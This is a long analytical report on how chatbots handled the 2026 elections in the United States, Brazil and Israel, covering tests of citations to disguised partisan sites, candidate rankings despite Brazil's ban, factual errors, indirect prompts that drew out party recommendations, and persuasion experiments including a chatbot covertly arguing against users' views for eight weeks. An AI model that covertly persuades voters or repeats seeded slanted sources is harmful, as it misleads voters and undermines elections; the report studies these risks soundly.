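A chatbot can cite a source and still reject its claim. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a separate test of six chatbots and four search engines, using 30 questions drawn from foreign propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a site in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that the chatbots linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines did, but failed less often. This suggests that citation rates are a poor measure of how often chatbots repeat falsehoods.

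The search engines did worse than the chatbots even though their standard was more forgiving. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or didn't challenge the question's premise, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information.

The best-documented answer in NPR's October test is slanted, but nobody has shown that it is false. McCann may well have had the most detailed published plan, since an entire website existed to publish his plans. But a voter could take that as a sign that he cared more about prices, when it may only mean that an anonymous supporter had written more pages. NewsGuard's finding is about hidden sponsors, not accuracy. The Post did find plain falsehoods, such as the Ballot Brief's error about Senator Jon Husted, which Copilot repeated, but the Ballot Brief doesn't pose as local news. None of the three tests reported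 how often a chatbot repeated a false statement from a partisan site posing as local news.

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI found that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. Most of the failing answers therefore had no factual error that Forum AI detected and failed for bias or their sources, on which reasonable judges disagree more than on factual errors.

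### The missing measurement

To know how often partisan sites reached voters, researchers would need a random sample of the questions voters actually asked chatbots. Some site owners have figures from real use. Ben Torres Ezrick told the Post that Microsoft's AI systems had referred to the Ballot Brief more than 680,000 times in 30 days, and Jacob Loukota said AI bots had cited Smarter.Vote 1.7 million times. If these numbers are right, both sites had a large audience through chatbots. But the numbers come from the owners, and researchers can't calculate a rate from them without the total number of election questions. Some of the references may also have come from automated queries, including tests like the Post's.

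In a Pew survey from February 2026, 13 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots to get news. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The surveys measured different activities, and neither counted people's questions to chatbots, so neither gives the total number asked.

AI companies have records of real conversations with their chatbots. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a copyright case, brought by publishers and authors, in which Microsoft produced 8.2 million Copilot conversations. Microsoft reported that 59,545 of them, or 0.7 per cent, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. Microsoft made that count to defend itself, and it didn't concern elections, but it shows that a company can search conversations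 on a large scale when it has a reason to. Searching for links to a list of known partisan sites should be easier than searching for copied text.

A useful study would draw election questions at random from such records, remove personal details and check the links in the original answers against a preset list of sites. People would then judge whether each answer repeated a false claim, carried over a slant or left out a sponsor, and record each of these separately. If the true citation rate were around 1 per cent, about 1,500 questions would be enough to estimate it to within half a percentage point. Council and state auditor races would need extra questions because few people ask about them.

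## Brazil and Israel: what is documented

Researchers in Brazil and Israel reported no network of websites built to feed chatbots content about either country's election, and so no narratives pushed by one. The American tests started with partisan websites that had already been found. The researchers in Brazil and Israel had no such list, so they asked chatbots about the election and studied the answers. Their reported findings concern errors, rankings and voting advice.

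Such sites may still have existed. The researchers weren't looking for them, and a study that counts false statements or vote recommendations can easily miss a disguised partisan source. Semafor's charge that partisans were manipulating chatbots in both countries may be right, but it needs separate evidence.

### Brazil's rules for chatbots

On 2 March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved rules on AI for the October elections, according to Richter (2026) in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. The chatbot rules are in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amends an older resolution on campaign advertising. It forbids companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even if a user asks. They also may not give opinions, state a preference, recommend a vote or otherwise favour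 or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly.

This is so broad that a strict judge might say a chatbot is prioritising a candidate whenever it lists the candidates for president, because one of them has to come first.

The ban applies to the companies' answers, not the pages behind them. A company probably breaks it if its chatbot repeats the phrase "the stronger choice" about a candidate, even though publishing 50 pages with that phrase doesn't break it. Another part of the resolution could apply to some hidden campaign sites. If a candidate leaves an existing web address off the registration papers, the campaign must register it with the electoral courts and wait 48 hours before using it. A campaign that secretly ran an imitation newspaper would presumably break this rule, but the court would first have to find out who ran the site.

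The resolution sets no specific penalty for a chatbot that gives voting advice. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but that the amounts aren't fixed in advance and a company could challenge them (The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box*, 2026). The resolution also requires internet companies to write plans for complying with it. The TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026), an order dated 27 July, ten weeks before the first round of voting, sets the terms for these plans and covers generative AI.

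Brazilian civil society groups found significant gaps in the main platforms' policies. Their report, signed by 66 organisations and described in Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says*, covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama as well as social media and messaging apps. Policies are only indirect evidence of how chatbots behave, but several groups tested chatbots directly.

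### Rankings after the ban

AFP tested chatbots in the weeks after the court set the rules, about six months before the election. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked candidates when asked which were best. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais. Freitas had already ruled out running for president.

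President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking a fourth term, ranked between second and fifth in the chatbots' lists. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival and a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, came last or didn't appear. OpenAI told AFP that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates", and Google said that Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. The Star gives examples but not the number of questions asked, so the test shows that chatbots were still ranking candidates after the ban, but not how often.

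*Boca de IA* (2026), by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), reports a first round of chatbot tests in March, before the court published its resolution. The researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and started a new conversation for every question, so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, and which candidate was best overall, on crime, on health and on the economy. They also asked who was the best candidate for governor in five states and whether voters could trust the voting system. ITS Rio repeated the tests in May with almost the same questions.

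| Chatbot | Answers with a ranking, March | Answers with a ranking, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |
| Average without Meta AI | 77% | 74% |

ITS Rio emphasises that rankings became more common after the court's ban, which was meant to reduce them. The whole increase came from Meta AI, which refused all election questions in March and was given a new model in early April. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly. The percentages for May are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, so Claude's rise represents only about four more answers. The results don't show that the ban made chatbots worse, and they give little sign that it improved them.

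ITS Rio also defined ranking strictly. The court had not yet explained what it meant by "rank" or "prioritise", so the researchers counted any ordering of candidates, whatever the basis. In May, Claude declined to name a best candidate because that was for each voter to decide, then listed the main contenders with their poll results, which few people would call an endorsement. Grok went further in an answer about crime, crediting Ronaldo Caiado in its "practical recommendation" with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state.

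### The sources behind the answers

The sources that chatbots cited are the closest these tests come to the question of seeding. On average, 30 per cent of each chatbot's answers in May referred to official sources such as the electoral courts or parties, up from 12 per cent in March. References to the press, polls and other informational sites rose from 55 to 75 per cent. (Another passage of the same report gives 27 and 69 per cent for May.)

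Some of these sources were poor. Meta AI cited Instagram and Facebook profiles. ChatGPT used Wikipedia and small local outlets. In one answer, it cited Condor Contabilidade, whose name suggests an accounting firm, for a list of likely presidential candidates.

ITS Rio does not suggest that anyone planted these pages for chatbots. Many firms publish topical articles just to attract visitors. But if chatbots can use an accountant's website as a source on who is running for president, they could also use a website built for that purpose.

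Perplexity relied on Polymarket, a foreign site where people bet on future events. When the researchers asked who was the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, it named Freitas as the "strongest" and cited the 82.5 per cent chance of winning that Polymarket gave him. Perplexity may have reported the odds accurately, but they measure his chance of winning rather than his merits as a candidate. Brazil had banned betting contracts on elections in April, so Perplexity was basing its answers on a market that could not legally operate there.

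### Ekō's test of four chatbots

Ekō, an international group that campaigns on corporate behaviour, examined the accuracy of chatbots' answers as well as their advice. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) describes how the group's researchers invented three Brazilian voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated preference. Between 24 June and 1 July, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions about voting rules, candidates, conspiracy theories and election news. They then checked the answers against election law, court decisions, official information and news reports.

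Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly wrong 24 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for ChatGPT and Grok and 8 per cent for Gemini. There were only 25 questions, so each counts for four percentage points, and the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT may be a single question. Meta AI's rate stands out more but is still based on very few errors. The mistakes included wrong information about election deadlines and the rights of voters and candidates, which could do harm without favouring anyone.

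Other errors concerned the candidates' families and scandals. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), a newspaper editorial about the study, quotes Meta AI's answer that Jair Bolsonaro was not in prison and had no final conviction. He was in prison after a court convicted him over an attempted coup. Another Meta AI answer was that a congressional inquiry into organised crime had confirmed payments connecting Flávio Bolsonaro with Daniel Vorcaro, a banker at the centre of a fraud investigation. The inquiry had closed months before their connection became public.

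The first of these errors flatters the Bolsonaros and the second damages them, so they don't suggest that Meta AI favoured a side.

The chatbots usually recommended a vote that matched the profile. Grok told the conservative voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro and added that voting for Lula made no sense for someone with that profile. It told the progressive voter to choose Lula. Both answers appear to break the court's rules, but they aren't false, and many voters with those profiles would have reached the same conclusions.

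### Planted pages, weak retrieval or the model

Nothing in these examples points to a planted page. The error about Jair Bolsonaro's conviction looks like outdated information, since the answer would have been correct earlier. Either the model relied on training data from before the conviction, or it found an old article and treated it as current. ITS Rio saw the same problem in May, when DeepSeek listed Caiado as a member of a party he had left.

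The claim about the inquiry is harder to explain, because no accurate page could have reported that an inquiry confirmed something its members hadn't yet heard about. The model probably combined two real stories, but it could have repeated the claim from a partisan page. Any links in the answer would help show which happened.

Grok's voting advice can be explained without any outside web page, because the researchers had given it the voter's beliefs and it matched them to a candidate. In March, ITS Rio found an even clearer model failure when Perplexity answered that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026, a claim no one has an obvious reason to plant.

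AFP's fact-checkers established that a picture of Flávio Bolsonaro with Vorcaro was fake, and found that Grok had called it real and given a date for the meeting. Grok may have misjudged the image and invented the date. It is also connected to X, so it might have retrieved the date from posts sharing the picture.

Perplexity's betting odds are the best example of weak retrieval, because the source is known and doesn't fit the question. For most of the other errors, the cause is still a guess. Researchers could narrow down the cause by asking each question twice, with web search on and off, and saving the links. An error that appears only with search on probably comes from a web page, and researchers can then check who published that page and when.

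### The weeks before Brazil's vote

On 2 September, the electoral court's disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasts this with a study of eight chatbots, which suggested that the court's assessment was too generous. According to the newsletter, chatbots mostly got election facts right but would pick a candidate if given the right prompt.

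A much larger test than Ekō's reached a similar conclusion. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reports on a study of 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations with chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The study found that the tools suggested candidates.

That is about 11 answers per conversation, and the length may help explain why researchers and the court disagreed. A chatbot can refuse to answer "Who should I vote for?" at first, then answer it after several questions about taxes, crime and the user's own opinions. A tester who stops at the first refusal would conclude that the chatbot behaves responsibly.

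In the Brazilian evidence, doubt about the voting system comes closest to a political narrative. *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) reports that InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, found AI tools reinforcing distrust of the voting system. The Brazilian Report also writes that chatbots cast doubt on the country's voting machines.

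These doubts are much older than the 2026 campaign. The electoral court barred Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false information about the electoral system around the 2022 election, and the dispute left a lot of text online. A chatbot could have picked up the doubts from ordinary news coverage, old posts or its training data, so the fact that it repeats them isn't evidence of new websites.

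Two days before the first round, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. The study found that chatbots avoided telling people how to vote. But when an answer mentioned both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula's name came first 98.7 per cent of the time.

According to the article, this order is not a sign of political preference, although it looks suspicious. Lula was the sitting president and led several of the first-round polls that chatbots had quoted in May, so a chatbot that listed candidates by office or by poll results would usually start with him. In AFP's small test in April, the chatbots put other politicians above Lula, so the order seems to depend heavily on the question and the date. Under ITS Rio's strict reading of the rules, a fixed order could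 still count as a ranking.

FGV published its results before voting began. None of these studies covers the presidential runoff of 25 October or the three-week campaign between the two remaining candidates, when new pages could have appeared.

### Israel's survey

The evidence from Israel is thinner. It consists mainly of a survey, a commercial simulation and warnings from experts.

The Israel Internet Association commissioned the survey of 1,005 people. Ynet's *One in four Israelis may use AI to decide vote in election* reports that one in four was considering using AI to help decide how to vote, but CTech's *AI Enters the Israeli Election* gives the wording as AI tools "or another online service". That wording could include a website that matches voters with parties through a questionnaire, so the share considering a chatbot may be lower. The sampling error is about three percentage points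 either way.

In the same survey, 71 per cent of people said they had seen fake news about the election, with little difference between right, centre and left. About 57 per cent said they had seen fake or impersonating accounts. These answers reflect people's perceptions, and people can mistake a true story they dislike for a fake one or miss a convincing fake. The figures also don't measure what chatbots were citing.

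The association advised voters not to treat chatbots as neutral authorities. It warned that their answers can be out of date, leave out context or contain invented quotations and sources. The advice is sensible, but it concerns faults that chatbots have even when no one is trying to manipulate them.

### The simulation of party choices

Chatoptic, an Israeli company that measures how often brands appear in chatbots' answers, tested which parties chatbots would recommend. According to QOSHE, the company created 26 fictional voters, including a farmer in the north, a young woman in Tel Aviv, and ultra-Orthodox and Arab voters. Each had an age, a background, fears and wishes. The company questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity as these voters and extracted 7,051 quotes from the answers. A dashboard showed which party each chatbot chose on which subjects, and how the choices differed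 between men and women.

Pavel Israelsky, one of the company's founders, found that chatbots wouldn't recommend a party when asked directly, but did when asked indirectly, such as through a request for examples of parties that put the cost of living first. A voter could reasonably ask that question without trying to get around a safeguard, and a chatbot that refused to answer it would be less useful for learning what the parties stand for.

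Israeli news sites supplied 84 per cent of the material and social media 4 per cent. Israelsky thinks this makes manipulation harder, because anyone can invent posts on social media but only reporters and editors can change a news site. That is true of an established newspaper, but not of a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, where an outsider builds the whole "newspaper". If Chatoptic sorted sites by their appearance, it would have counted an imitation as a news site.

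The remaining 12 per cent, or roughly 850 quotes if the shares refer to quotes, came from other kinds of source. Party websites, government pages and encyclopaedias could easily account for all of it, but so could a few seeded sites, so a list of the web addresses would be more useful than the percentages.

In Israel, openly partisan outlets may matter more than disguised ones. The article gives Channel 14 as an example of an outlet with a clear political agenda. If chatbots rely on such outlets, they can repeat the arguments of the parties those outlets favor without anyone building a fake site. Because the source is known, a chatbot could address the slant by naming the outlet and its leaning.

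Chatoptic works in generative engine optimisation, so it benefits when clients believe that visibility in chatbots matters. Its simulation used invented voters and what the article calls sophisticated comparative questions. The simulation shows that chatbots can be led to recommend parties, but real voters' questions might produce very different results.

### Warnings about turnout

According to Emarat Al Youm's summary of the Semafor report, the Times of Israel warned that chatbots could discourage people from voting. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, an expert in law and technology at the Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, makes a similar argument in *Israel's first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test*, a post on the newspaper's blog site. This may not be the article Semafor used.

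The post argues that campaigns increasingly focus on whether people will vote at all and whether they will accept the result. It gives two examples, neither involving a chatbot: a WhatsApp message, apparently from a friend, about violence at a polling station, and a video of an official announcing that the election has been postponed.

Shwartz Altshuler writes of chatbots that "a race is already underway to poison, bias, or exploit these systems". This is the most direct claim about seeding in the Israeli material, but it is an expert's judgement about a danger, not a report of a case. The post names no site, operator or affected answer.

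A voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close and gets the wrong time may arrive too late to vote. Ekō found that chatbots gave wrong election deadlines in Brazil, apparently without anyone trying to cause the errors. A page with a false closing time for one town might have little competition in search results, but the Israeli material describes no such page.

### Israel's Central Elections Committee

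Before the campaign, the committee that runs Israel's elections planned a discussion of AI and foreign interference after a request from Eitan Ginzburg, a member of parliament who sat on the committee, according to Ynet's *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*. Ginzburg asked the committee's chair, the judge Noam Sohlberg, to require labels on AI-made campaign material and disclosure when campaigns use AI to target individual voters. He also wanted the committee to appoint an AI adviser. Around the same time, the state comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, warned that the country was unprepared for foreign influence on the vote.

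Ynet wrote its article before the meeting, so it covers proposals, not decisions. Most of them concern what campaigns publish, while Brazil's rules also restrict the answers that AI companies' products may give.

Another item on the agenda could matter more for seeding. Ginzburg wanted to extend to all platforms a 2022 rule that requires election advertisements to disclose who is behind them. If the committee treated a partisan website as an advertisement, the site's owner would have to name the sponsor. A chatbot could still omit the name when summarising the page, as some chatbots did with the notices on sites that Israel's government pays for.

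Israel sponsored those sites, which Clock Tower X runs for an American audience, so they are not evidence about Israel's own election.

### Compared with the United States

The American evidence includes named websites, the minute each was registered, and chatbot answers that link to them. In Brazil, researchers have collected many chatbot answers and shown that chatbots make errors, rank candidates and give voting advice, but they haven't connected any of this to a planted site. The Israeli evidence on chatbots' answers comes from one company's simulation.

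Forum AI's American test, which Bloomberg reported in May, found factual errors in a larger share of election answers than Ekō found in Brazil. The two groups asked different questions and judged the answers differently, so their error rates aren't a basis for comparing how badly each country's voters were served, and neither rate measures seeding.

Some of the contrast probably arises because the investigations started in different places. The Brazilian researchers started with chatbots' answers, which is a good way to find bad advice but makes a website's hidden owner hard to identify.

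Sites like these also have different opportunities in the three elections. Israelis vote for national party lists, so few contests are so obscure that the web has almost nothing on them. Brazilians also elect members of Congress and state assemblies from thousands of candidates, many of whom get very little coverage. These are the Brazilian races most like the ones the 37 American sites covered. In its first two rounds, ITS Rio asked only about the president and five governors, leaving candidates for Congress to later rounds.

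Researchers who kept the links from the chatbot answers they have already collected could search those links for planted sites. They could list every website the chatbots cited, pick out those that appeared in 2026, and check who owns them and whom they praise. The researchers who studied Latvia's election sorted chatbots' sources in a similar way.

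## Whether the answers change votes

The tests in the United States, Brazil and Israel recorded chatbots' answers but didn't track how voters acted afterwards. A planted page changes a vote only if a voter asks a chatbot about the race, the answer draws on the page and keeps its slant, and the voter believes the answer and cares enough about it to vote differently. Some voters drop out at every step, so the estimated share of voters affected falls quickly even if the guess for each step is generous.

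### The chain in one district

Suppose 300,000 people vote in Ellen Marsh's fictional House district, where her consultant secretly pays for the Millbrook Ledger. Every percentage in this table is invented.

| Step | Share who go on to this step | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot | 50% | 150,000 |
| Asks it about the House race | 10% | 15,000 |
| Gets an answer that draws on the Ledger | 20% | 3,000 |
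| Gets an answer that keeps the slant | 50% | 1,500 |
| Believes it | 30% | 450 |
| Changes their vote | 5% | about 22 |

That is roughly one voter in 13,000. If all 22 switch from Marsh's opponent to Marsh, her margin improves by 44 votes, because her opponent loses each vote Marsh gains.

Doubling any one percentage doubles the result, so the steps that matter most are those where the guess could be furthest from the truth. Surveys measure chatbot use fairly well. The share of answers that draw on the site is much less certain, since in NPR's test it was about half for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. The share of believers who change their vote is also close to a pure guess. Varying these two steps, and leaving the rest alone, gives these numbers of changed votes:

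| | 1% of believers change their vote | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of answers draw on the site | under 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 20% of answers | 4 or 5 | 22 | 90 |
| 50% of answers | 11 | 56 | 225 |

### How many voters ask

Surveys can replace the guesses in the first two steps. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October, about three weeks before the midterms. In that survey, 8 per cent said they were using chatbots to get information about the election.

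Among those users, 76 per cent looked for candidates' positions and 71 per cent checked things they had heard elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey. Forty per cent wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. These shares come from only 427 people, so they could be off by nearly six percentage points.

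About 6 per cent of adults (76 per cent of 8 per cent) used chatbots to look up candidates' positions. Some of them will have asked only about a Senate or governor's race. If half asked about the House race, they would make up about 9,000 of the 300,000 voters in Marsh's district, compared with 15,000 in the invented version. The true number could be lower, because voters tend to be older than adults in general and only 4 per cent of people aged 50 or over used chatbots this way. It could be higher, because some people would have asked after the survey, in the last two weeks of the campaign.

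News reports have also quoted a much larger figure from an earlier Pew survey. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, writes that 42 per cent of chatbot users search for information with them. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows that 42 per cent is the share of all adults, and that the share among chatbot users is 86 per cent. The question covered information of any kind, so neither figure measures interest in elections.

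Other surveys have found more political use by asking broader questions. *Views on AI in elections*, Verasight's March survey of 1,000 adults, found that about 56 per cent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44 per cent did at least sometimes. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll by Change Research in which 15 per cent of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew's 8 per cent is the best figure for the chain because it counts people who said they were already asking about this election.

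Even people who ask chatbots about elections don't do so often. In the last week of September, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent were requests for a voting recommendation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) takes these figures from an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 conversations. The figures are compatible with Pew's result, since a person who asks about the election in one of 200 conversations still counts as an election user.

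The chain leaves out people who never open a chatbot but read the AI summaries above search results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten adults read these summaries. In NPR's test, Google's summaries didn't cite the 37 sites promoting Democrats, so that network probably gained little from this larger audience. A site that the summaries did cite could reach many more voters than the chain assumes.

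### Experiments on persuasion

Effects on beliefs and votes are harder to measure. The best-known evidence comes from two studies published on 4 December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science. Both found that chatbots could change political opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, the model tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards that position, and those who had disagreed with it at the start moved 15.2 points. With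 the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimates rose to 15.9 points for all participants and 26.5 points for those who had initially disagreed.

The researchers found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change remained a month after people had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

The Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots' effect on voters' preferences in four experiments, covering the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. After three to five rounds of conversation, participants' preferences shifted by much more than studies of political advertising usually find, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Chatbots could move people towards the candidate they liked less,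 whether that was Trump or Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

The chatbots in the Science study persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling a model to make up facts produced more inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. That suggests an accurate but one-sided page about Marsh could be as useful to her campaign as a false one.

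### Why the results don't carry over directly

The researchers told these chatbots to persuade people, but a chatbot answering a voter's question about Marsh's housing plan has no such instruction. It writes a few sentences, perhaps one based on the Ledger and another on her opponent's website, and the voter moves on. The experiments also guaranteed a long political conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because it is unclear how many people would have such conversations outside a survey.

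A smaller comparison in the same study, in which some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model, is closer to an ordinary chatbot answer. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about seven points. So a short text can shift opinions without a conversation. But the model wrote these messages to persuade, and agreeing with a statement on a survey is much easier than changing a vote.

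Some of the differences could make a slanted answer more persuasive. Participants in the Nature experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds (Nature Asia, 2025). *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could talk people out of economic misconceptions, and found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased. A voter whose answer comes from the Ledger has little reason to be on guard, since chatbots in NewsGuard's audit almost never identified such sites as partisan.

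### A test in ordinary use

Velez and colleagues published a more realistic experiment on 25 November 2026, three weeks after the midterms. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

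| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Lack of exposure explains only part of this result. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did receive the argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

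Compared with people who had an ordinary chatbot, participants also rated their chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment tested the effect of a company secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, whereas an outsider who plants a page changes only what the chatbot finds. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that slanted sources could have larger effects than those they measured. A voter who asks about a candidate has also already raised the subject, which was the hardest step for their chatbot. However, they chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

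### The estimate with better numbers

These results allow a second estimate for Marsh's district, where about 9,000 voters ask about the race. NPR asked about races that the network covered, so its results suit a district with a site like the Ledger. One-third is a fair compromise between ChatGPT's rate and Gemini's, which leaves 3,000 voters. No test has measured how often the slant carries over into the answers, so this estimate keeps the guess of 50 per cent, leaving 1,500.

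The experiment by Velez and colleagues can supply an estimate for the last two steps. Its one-point average change includes people who never saw the argument. Adjusting for them gives about two points per person reached, or 30 votes in Marsh's district. The 21 points from the open conversation would give about 315 votes.

The lower estimate is the better guess, because the higher one assumes that a sentence or two from the Ledger persuades people as well as a chatbot openly arguing for a side. Even 315 votes is about 0.1 per cent of the total, which would decide only an exceptionally close race. Thirty votes would almost never change a result, though a network that covers ten close districts has ten chances to do so.

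### The sceptical case

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that the AI disaster many people predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen. They think party loyalty, social identity and economic circumstances shape votes far more than AI-made content does, and that campaigns struggle to get voters' attention at all.

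Skeptics' best evidence comes from ordinary campaigning. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine more experiments by the same researchers also found an average effect of zero. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If hundreds of professional advertisements barely affect voters, a line from the Kalamazoo Beacon in a chatbot's answer is unlikely to do much.

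The main reply is that a chatbot can give a source credibility it lacks on its own, as the Council on Foreign Relations warned the day before the midterms. Voters usually recognise an advertisement as persuasion, and they may be less sceptical of an answer they asked for. Simon and Altay's own evidence gives this reply some support, since they report that people tend to believe claims they have heard repeatedly, but not when they don't trust the source. The Beacon has no reputation, but some voters trust ChatGPT. The 71 per cent of election users in Pew's survey who checked claims with a chatbot were relying on it to judge what was true.

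Trust in chatbots has limits. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot moved more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of these studies tested the credibility argument directly by comparing the same slanted paragraph on its own website and in a chatbot's answer.

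The sceptical case is strongest for races like Marsh's, where most voters can rely on the party label. It is weaker for a city council race in which the ballot shows no parties and voters have never heard of the candidates, because a short, favourable answer might be most of what a voter knows about a candidate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, two researchers who commented on the Nature study, warned that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", as Nature Asia quotes them. In a council race, a single site like the Wolverine State Report could create that imbalance. Few people ask chatbots about such races, but each answer could have more influence on the voter who reads it.

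## What companies and regulators have done, and what defences can do

Before election day, NPR told Google and OpenAI about the 37 sites promoting Democrats. Google replied that it had taken "swift action" over the site that had ranked above Ballotpedia. Its statement, as Bot Mutiny reports it, doesn't specify which policy the site violated or what action Google took, and it covers only that site, not the whole network.

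OpenAI replied that it acts when people point out problems. NPR then asked ChatGPT the same question five times, and it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time. If OpenAI had cut the site's chance of appearing in each answer to 50 per cent, five citations in a row would have had only about a 3 per cent chance. OpenAI had therefore almost certainly not dealt with the Beacon for that question by then, though it may have changed other answers or made a fix later. NPR could not tell what had changed.

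OpenAI argues that people can judge "a range of sources" for themselves. This requires them to tell those sources apart, which chatbots' answers rarely help them do.

ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief much less often after the Washington Post contacted OpenAI. The company may have responded more effectively to the Post, but Ballotpedia's return could also explain the fall.

Microsoft has said much less, although Copilot relied on the Ballot Brief far more than ChatGPT did. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Microsoft had apparently not updated its election commitments since the previous cycle. Meta's election statement didn't mention safeguards for its chatbot, and xAI, the developer of Grok, had no clear election policy. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes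 how companies responded when NPR asked about a different problem, wrong voting information. Microsoft and Meta gave general statements, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not reply.

### The election teams

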